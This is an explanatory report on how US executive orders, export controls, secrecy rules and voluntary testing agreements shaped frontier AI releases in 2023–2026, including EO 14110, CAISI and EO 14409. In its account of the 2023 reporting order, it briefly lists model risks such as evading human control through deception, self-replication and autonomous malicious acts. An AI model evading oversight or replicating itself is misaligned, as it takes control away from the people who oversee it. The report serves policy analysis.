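# Executive Action and Confidentiality in the Release of Frontier AI Models

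## Executive orders, secrecy rules and release decisions

No U.S. federal law requires a company to get permission before it releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The developer decides when to release a model, to whom and in what form. In 2026, however, the federal government gained considerable influence over these release decisions for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced models of their time. It did so through executive orders, export controls and testing agreements, which a president or an agency can use without a new vote in Congress. Officials also kept part of the resulting rules secret.

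In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to go further and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also override state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier-AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though President Donald Trump called it morally binding.

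### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an introduction written for Congress, that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. Presidents have nonetheless issued such orders since George Washington asked the heads of his departments for an account of their affairs. An order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated.

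The simplest use of an executive order is to instruct agencies about their own conduct. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord Trump also signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. Civil servants have to follow the order, but newspapers and software companies can still write "AI".

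The head of a government can also direct the terms of its agencies' purchases. In 2026, California's governor issued an order that set up a certification framework for companies selling AI to the state. A company that dislikes such terms can decline to sell to the government, but their effect may reach beyond government sales. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) observed of the California framework that standards written for one purpose can quickly shape what the wider market expects.

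An executive order affects private business most when it activates a power that a statute already grants. The Defense Production Act authorises the president to make firms put national-defence contracts first, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump issued an order finding that meat and poultry met the Act's criteria, and delegated the powers to the Secretary of Agriculture. The order established that the Act applied, and any duty that then fell on a meat processor came from the Act itself.

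An executive order cannot impose duties on a private firm without a statute or a constitutional power behind it, and the Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills on that ground. An order can still encourage voluntary action, and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014) counts influencing the behaviour of private citizens among the ordinary uses of presidential directives. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is partly of this type, because it tells agencies to design a voluntary review for models with advanced cyber capabilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, disclaims any mandatory licence and any right enforceable in court. A developer therefore cannot sue on the order itself. It would normally have to challenge an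 agency's action to carry out the order, because, as Richards notes, courts do not review the president's own acts under the main statute on administrative procedure.

Orders are also easy to undo. President Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president's directions are not always public, either. The law requires executive orders to be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but exempts those that apply only to federal agencies and their staff. Presidents can instead write a memorandum, which has the same legal force if they have the authority to issue it. A direction to agencies about how to handle AI models could therefore be left out of the Federal Register, although Order 14409 was published there.

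### The stages of a release

Public discussion tends to treat release as a single event. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access instead, from fully closed through staged, hosted and cloud-based access to downloadable and fully open. For the question of who can intervene, four stages are enough: internal use, selected partners, paid access and downloadable weights. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model.)

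During internal use, only the developer's staff can work with the model. The government may not know the model exists unless the company reports it, voluntarily or because a statute requires it. Officials can ask for early access, and some developers have agreed in advance to give it. Export law applies even at this stage. An export-control directive is a Commerce Department instruction that forbids sending a technology abroad or showing it to foreign nationals, including the developer's own employees, without permission.

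Selected partners get access next, usually organisations that will use the model to find and repair security flaws before anyone can exploit them. There are few enough of them for officials to discuss individual names, and under Order 14409 the government and the developer are expected to choose these "trusted partners" together. OpenAI introduced what it called a "staged release" for GPT-2 in 2019, before the government took an interest in the practice, to give people time to assess the model's properties and effects. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the restricted launches of 2026 as more a consolidation of that approach than a break with it.

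With paid access, customers send requests to a model that stays on servers under the developer's control. Researchers call this structured access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. A government that can command the developer can therefore still restrict access after launch. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. RUSI reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid difficulties in complying.

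This kind of control ends once anyone can download a model's weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes such models from fully open ones, where the developer also publishes the training data and source code. The difference matters little to a government, because in both cases copies sit on machines that the developer cannot reach. Officials can try to stop further downloads or prosecute people who misuse the model, but they cannot recall it. That is one reason why *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) places the release of weights last in a staged release, after a period of hosted access and only if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. The federal review, by contrast, may exempt such models, under a plan that Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in August 2026 in *White House AI vetting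 plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

A state that controls the supply of advanced chips keeps a little leverage after a model's weights are published, because it can make them harder to use, at least for some people and for a while. Large models need a great deal of computing power to run, which is why *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and giving people practical access to it.

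### Four kinds of confidentiality

Reports about these models use the word "secret" for arrangements that have little in common legally.

| Kind | Who may see the information | What protects it | Who can lift the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | People with a security clearance and a need to know | Executive Order 13526 of 2009, backed by criminal law | The classifying official, that official's superiors, or the president |
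| Unclassified but withheld | Anyone the agency or the White House chooses | Sometimes a rule on sensitive material, sometimes only a decision not to publish | The office that holds it, or a court under freedom-of-information law |
| Trade secrets | The company and those it tells in confidence | State and federal trade-secret law | The company, or an agency where a law authorises disclosure |
| Non-disclosure terms | People whom the agreement covers | A contract between company and agency | Both parties, or the agreement's own expiry date |

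Classified information is information that the government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. An official with the necessary authority identifies the damage, marks the material Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and sets a date or event for its declassification. The system covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so a company's own test results do not become classified just because they are alarming. The government can classify its own criteria for assessing models, and Order 14409 calls for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray concluded that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria.

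Some material goes unpublished even though it carries no classification marking. Unlike classified material, it may have no declassification date, no named official who made the decision, and no clearance for which an outsider could apply. One example is the framework that sets out the federal review of models. Order 14409 uses the word "classified" for the benchmarking process but not for the framework. Yet *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when the White House announced the framework's completion in August 2026, it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

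A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. For an AI developer, this can include the weights, the training data and details of the model's design. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies joining the federal review may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of internal attack tests. A federal statute makes it a crime for government employees to reveal trade secrets they learn through their work unless a law authorises the disclosure, but the company is free to publish its own secrets whenever it likes.

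Non-disclosure terms in a contract between a developer and an agency set out what each side may reveal and to whom. They can cover material that no other rule protects, such as the date of a test or the fact that it took place. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Order 14409 likewise makes government access subject to "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and leaves the wording to negotiation. Such terms cannot override a statute, and in June 2026 the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* still listed freedom-of-information and privilege protections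 among the open questions.

A single test report can fall under several of these protections at once. Suppose it describes the developer's training method, which is a trade secret, and gives a score on a classified test, and a contract forbids both parties to discuss the result. The score stays classified even if the company waives its trade secret, and the contract still applies if the government declassifies the score.

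### When a request works like a command

De facto licensing occurs when no law requires permission to release a model but developers wait for it because refusing to wait would harm them. The government that asks a developer to delay a launch is also a large customer, can restrict exports, and influences which organisations get early access to the strongest models. A developer that refuses breaks no law, but it may lose a contract or receive a directive that closes its product to foreign users. The official who makes the request does not have to mention these consequences. Order 14409 does not specify what happens to companies that stay out of the review, which Arnold & Porter noted leaves agencies room to develop incentives. Competitors add to the pressure. Ropes & Gray argued that once most of them take part, a voluntary framework tends to become the standard of care by which others judge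 the companies that did not.

Whether the United States now has de facto licensing is disputed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, says that it does. It cites, among other evidence, OpenAI's statement of 26 June 2026, two weeks after the directive against Anthropic, that it was starting its GPT-5.6 models with a limited preview at the government's request. The text of the order suggests otherwise. Outside observers cannot easily tell whether a company is delaying a release out of fear or for its own reasons. Developers staged releases before any of these instruments existed, and early dealings with the government can bring commercial advantages that RUSI thinks may outweigh the inconvenience. What happens to a developer that refuses a government request would be stronger evidence.

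### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkfield has finished a model with strong hacking skills and plans to sell access in eight weeks. An executive order requires an agency to offer testing to developers, but Larkfield may decline. It accepts, partly because it has a bid pending with the Defense Department, whose purchasing terms favour tested models.

Before the tests begin, Larkfield and the agency sign non-disclosure terms about what the testers may keep and whom they may tell. Larkfield hands over a description of its training method, which remains its trade secret. The agency measures the model against a classified threshold and tells the company that the model passes it. Only Larkfield's two employees with clearances can learn why. The agency then cites unpublished guidance and asks Larkfield to spend four extra weeks with selected partners. Larkfield can read only the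 pages of the guidance that the agency shows it, and its customers cannot read any.

No law prevents the company from selling access on the planned date, but it waits because of the bid and its foreign customers. If it had gone ahead, an export-control directive could have required it to cut off those customers after the launch. It could have complied the same day because the model runs on servers it controls. If the company had posted the weights instead, a directive could at most have stopped it from offering further downloads.

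## The 2023 reporting order and the voluntary testing agreements

The federal government first used executive power over frontier models to gather information about them, without restricting their release. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, mostly told agencies what to study, write and plan, but Section 4.2 applied to private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from the developers of the most powerful models. The government also built up a voluntary arrangement in which developers let its scientists test models before launch. President Donald Trump later ended the reporting requirement, but the voluntary testing continued and expanded.

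### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. The definition covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Models were covered even if their developers added safeguards to prevent users from accessing these abilities.

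Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, including how they protected those runs from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. They had to describe what they had done about the findings. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and the possibility of self-replication. This interim rule left a gap because a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

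Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to disclose its location and total computing power. Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for foreign customers of American cloud services. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who trained a large, potentially dangerous model on their machines.

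### The compute threshold

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computation the training will take but not whether the model will be good at hacking. Biden therefore based the duty on computation. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences such as DNA.

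The usual estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per training token, a token being a word or part of a word. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each of them. So:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is about a third of the threshold, and its developer would have owed no report under the provisional test. A model with a trillion parameters crosses the line at about 17 trillion tokens. A biological model gets there far sooner: with 10 billion parameters, it passes the lower threshold at about 1.7 trillion tokens. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each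 token, and for them the estimate counts only that fraction.)

The provisional threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, on machines in one data centre with fast connections between them. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. In practice, training is well below full speed, and at 40 per cent the same job would take about a month.

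The computation used to train a model is easy to measure but only a rough indicator of how dangerous the model is. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argued in a letter to Trump that any threshold based on the model alone may become obsolete, since a system's abilities also depend on the software built around the model. The group proposed instead to cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on computation for frontier training in the past year or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Biden's order addressed the same problem by having the Commerce Department regularly update the technical conditions for reporting.

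### The Defense Production Act and its confidentiality clause

Biden imposed this duty on private firms under the Defense Production Act, using a less familiar part of it than the powers over contracts and supplies. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* entitles the president to demand reports and inspect records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he thinks this necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in jail, or both, according to PolicyRisk's plain-language guide, *Title 50, §4555*. The prospect of jail would matter more to executives than the fine, which would be trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

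The same section protects the information companies hand over. If a company marks information as confidential, or the president treats it as confidential, officials may not release it unless withholding it would harm the national defence. Wilfully breaking this rule carries the same penalties as refusing to report. The clause let the government see the reports while keeping them from competitors and the public, and a company could still publish its own test results. The protection applied without negotiation, unlike the non-disclosure terms in a testing agreement.

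In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) traces the proposed rule to Biden's order and the Act's powers to collect information. Developers would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of training runs and computing cluster acquisitions above set thresholds, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. A covered company with nothing to report would have had to confirm that each quarter. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, two months before Biden left office.

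Neither the order nor the proposed rule could have blocked a release. Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to approve or refuse a model and set no waiting period between a report and a launch. Companies were legally required to report, but reporting an alarming result did not break the law. A developer could have told the government that its model helped novices design a pathogen and started selling the model the next day. To stop the launch, officials would have needed some other legal power or the developer's cooperation.

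### The objection to using a production statute

Opponents of the order objected that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, and that Biden was using it to supervise the safety of a commercial product. Trump invoked the Act for meat processors in 2020 because he was worried about a meat shortage, but nobody in 2023 feared a shortage of language models. On this view, demanding test results on self-replication has little to do with carrying out a law about production, and if a president may demand any data by mentioning national defence, there is no real limit on the power to collect information.

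The defence rests first on the Act's text, which largely lets the president decide what information to seek. The Act also expressly allows him to study whether American industry can support the national defence, and the government had long used it for such surveys. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed its proposal among its existing regulations on these surveys. It argued that AI systems must be reliable, able to withstand cyberattacks and hard for adversaries to misuse to serve national defence. Orrick's *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements Tracking the Development of Foundational AI Models* (2024), another law firm's account, also reports the bureau's view that the government must be ready to act to ensure that the models are safe and reliable.

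The defence is more convincing for some parts of section 4.2 than for others. The location of big clusters and the risk of a foreign state stealing the weights are ordinary subjects for a survey of the defence industry. Red-team results fit less well, particularly for models that the military had no plan to buy, although a request for information burdens a company much less than an order to make or withhold a product. No court settled the matter while the duty was in force. A narrower reporting duty would be easier to defend, such as the one Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to impose under the Act in May 2026. It would cover only cyber risks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones "that have national defense relevance".

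Trump revoked the requirement on 20 January 2025, calling it overly burdensome and inimical to innovation, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The duty had lasted less than a year, even if Commerce had met its 90-day deadline. Trump soon told senior officials to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). But he could not repeal the statute. Its power to collect information lasts as long as the Act is in force and for two years afterwards, so a president could bring the reports back without asking Congress.

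### Testing by agreement

The voluntary testing began under Biden at the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. The institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication.

Two months later, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which AGORA reproduces, made the institute the main federal contact for private developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests before and after release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests for cyberattack risks, and the Department of Energy would do so for nuclear and radiological risks. The memorandum gave instructions to government agencies, but companies could refuse to take part. Even the instruction to test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days, was "subject to private sector cooperation".

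These tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do such things. The institute would give the results and any suggested fixes to the developer, other agencies and the president's national security adviser. It could not order the developer to make changes, even if the tests revealed a serious danger to the public. At least once a year, the institute would also send the president a summary. Biden did not require it to publish that summary, and the memorandum had a classified annex. The 180 days ended on 22 April 2025, three months into Trump's term.

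Trump's administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* describes this as a turn from safety evaluation towards standards and coordination with industry, but the institute's working role changed less than this suggests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI industry's main contact for testing, which is nearly the role that Biden's memorandum had given its predecessor, and CAISI renegotiated and kept the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its announced purpose did narrow, since Biden had asked the testers to consider discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate, while CAISI spoke of national security and international competition in its 2026 announcement.

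### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Officials were by then alarmed at the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had given only to selected organisations. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

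The announcement was gone within a week. By the afternoon of Monday 11 May, its address led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Commerce and the White House did not immediately respond to questions, and The Next Web found no public statement from the three companies. No one said that the agreements had ended. NIST had also emailed the text to subscribers, so the deletion did little to hide the contents.

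The announcement is still the best public guide to the terms, since NIST did not release the contracts with it.

| Subject | What the announcement disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | CAISI may evaluate models before and after release | How early a developer must supply a model, and how long a test may last |
| Form of the model | Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards | Which developers do so, and for which models |
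| Testers | Evaluators from across government may take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce | Who may keep the model or the results |
| Secrecy | The agreements allow testing in classified environments | The confidentiality terms, and whether a developer can veto publication |
| Consequences | The work should encourage "voluntary product improvements" | What happens if the developer disagrees with a finding |
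| Duration | The wording allows for rapid changes in AI | When the agreements expire and how either side can leave |

Testers benefit from access to a model without its safeguards. A safeguarded model may refuse to write an attack that it is able to write, so testing it would measure its refusals more than its ability. Such access is also a good reason for confidentiality, because a model without safeguards would be useful to a criminal too.

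The announcement did not give CAISI a veto over launches, and it did not require developers to wait for a test to finish. It also mentioned no route of appeal, though developers have less to appeal against without a veto. They would have more if Trump adopted another proposal in the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was to award federal contracts only to developers that had completed an evaluation and received "a greenlight for release". This would amount to de facto licensing for companies that wanted government business.

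### What CAISI has published

The public has seen the results of only a few of those 40-odd evaluations. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published findings from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in both cases after the model had gone on sale. Later reports dealt with Chinese models. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, including their security weaknesses, on 30 September 2025, and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without the company's agreement and owed it no confidentiality. An American developer that hands over an unreleased model can much more easily insist that the results stay confidential.

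On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out Executive Order 14409, which had just assigned other agencies to build a classified cyber benchmark. CAISI could continue testing internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the *Journal*'s account. The officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

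In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA should examine threats to national security, but argued that open findings help other researchers and deter businesses from using insecure Chinese models. His case is strongest for the DeepSeek reports, which concerned models that anyone could already download and examine, and weaker for a detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into a network. Officials could still publish a summary of such an account without the method. Americans for Responsible Innovation had suggested a similar approach in May, with a public catalogue of findings that left out trade secrets and dangerous details. Because the pause was not a classification decision, any results that carry no classification marking are unclassified but withheld, and outsiders cannot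 tell how many there are.

The silence had lasted five months by 8 November, when ABC News published an Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI then had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had left after four days, reportedly under pressure, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

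Control of the centre was meanwhile moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in *The Information*, said in October that three senior CAISI officials would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI when, by the *Journal*'s account, he and others told it to stop publishing. Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might now alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expected the centre to gain more influence, and perhaps more money, from being closer to the president.

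## Executive Order 14409 and its classified test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. Anthropic said the model was so good with code that only the most skilled humans could beat it at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eight weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for a classified test of such abilities and a voluntary procedure for showing the strongest models to the government early.

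### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the company had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

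Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Under Project Glasswing, 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

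Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The White House also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. He pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government, yet officials had not scrutinised its wider distribution in the same way. If the reports are right, the government was influencing Anthropic's choice of partners before any order provided for it. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations.

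### The May draft and the cancelled signing

Officials negotiated the order for weeks, disagreeing about who should test models and how strictly. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that described three camps. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as Trump's AI adviser, wanted as little interference as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos,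 and Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily show the government their models first.

The resulting draft followed the third approach, with a window of up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he called off the ceremony when some of them were already on their way to Washington. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

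Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credits the three men with persuading the White House, helped by sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly disputed having pressed for the order's cancellation. Sacks's argument is the best documented. He reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting would become de facto licensing and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week, he had reportedly indicated he would not oppose the plan.

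Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order, as did many of Trump's allies. Some allies wanted it to go further. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had signed a letter urging Trump to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Most of these accounts rest on anonymous sources. Trump may not have needed much persuading; one source told Axios that he "just hates regulation".

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the plan within days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several large AI companies helped by telling officials that models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off a decision forever. Trump approved a 30-day version on the night of Monday 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Aides finished the text the next morning and Trump signed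 it in private.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the cancelled version as stricter and credited Sacks with winning a shorter window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models. It also said that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. Yet the leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, was already voluntary and confined to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and it contained the licensing clause word for word. The only important difference between the texts is the change from 90 days to 30, though the signed version also names the Secretary of Commerce, where the draft named only the director of NIST. Sacks may have won the other points earlier in the negotiations, but they cannot explain why Trump refused the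 draft and signed the final version.

### What section 3 provides

Trump cited "the Constitution and the laws" as authority for the order, but no particular statute. Section 3, which covers frontier models, did not need one because it instructs his own agencies and only invites companies to take part.

He told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build the test within 60 days, by 1 August 2026. CISA protects civilian federal networks and is a different body from CAISI, which the order does not mention. The three had to consult Wiles, Cairncross, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws attention to Wiles's inclusion.

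A benchmark is a standard set of scored tasks that testers use to compare models. This one measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not define the phrase, but it presumably covers the skills Mythos had shown, such as finding flaws and writing programs to exploit them. The order provides no equivalent test for help with biological or chemical weapons, which Biden's reporting rules had covered.

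The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, other officials of the Department of War (the Defense Department). The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to particular models, or does both. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien interpret the order to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the director then designates the models. The director need not follow the other officials' advice. Section 3 does not require the director to give reasons, meet a deadline or consider a developer's objection.

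Developers may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, they may give officials access to it before trusted partners receive it, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. They may also help officials choose those partners.

The order contains no list of eligible partners and no procedure for selecting them. It states only that early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Partners need not be large technology companies, since section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. Officials and developers are to "collaborate" on the choice, but the order does not specify who prevails if they disagree. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that this could create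 a tiered system in which certain companies get the most capable models first. For example, a bank that could scan its software with such a model two months before its competitors would have an advantage.

Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers they hold under other laws. Axios overstated the effect of section 3(c) when it described it as language prohibiting licensing and similar requirements. The clause did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against Fable 5 ten days after the signing.

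### When the 30 days end

Press reports differ on which release the 30-day window precedes. WIRED, O'Brien and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials would get a model up to 30 days before its public release. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the window comes before release to trusted partners.

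Roll Call is right, because section 3(b)(ii) allows officials access for at most 30 days before developers plan to release their models "to other trusted partners". The leaked draft used the same words but set a longer period, and the Congressional Research Service reads the final text the same way. The word "other" suggests that the government is also a trusted partner, one that gets access first.

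The difference affects how long the public may have to wait. Partners get access after officials and before the public, and the order sets no minimum or maximum length for that stage. If the window ran up to public release instead, customers could buy a model within 30 days of officials first getting access to it. A developer that plans to skip the partners has no obvious date from which to count back the window. Thirty days is also only a maximum, so giving officials access for a weekend would satisfy the text. Once the window ends, section 3 gives officials no power to approve or refuse the release, whatever they have found.

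Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the first section, is training a model called Heron and expects it to be good at hacking. The order sets only one interval in this calendar.

| Date | Event | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Larkfield asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model | The developer decides when to ask |
| 15 March | The NSA director designates Heron | Assumption: the order sets no deadline for an answer |
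| 22 March | Larkfield signs confidentiality terms and gives officials access | Assumption: the two sides negotiate the terms |
| 21 April | Trusted partners get access | The order's maximum of 30 days |
| 2 June | Larkfield puts Heron on general sale | Assumption: six weeks with partners, for which the order sets no limit |

Heron goes on sale 93 days after Larkfield's first question. If the window had ended at public release, as WIRED and others reported, Heron could have gone on sale on 21 April. Under the May draft, a full 90-day review would have delayed the partners' access until 20 June and the general sale until 1 August.

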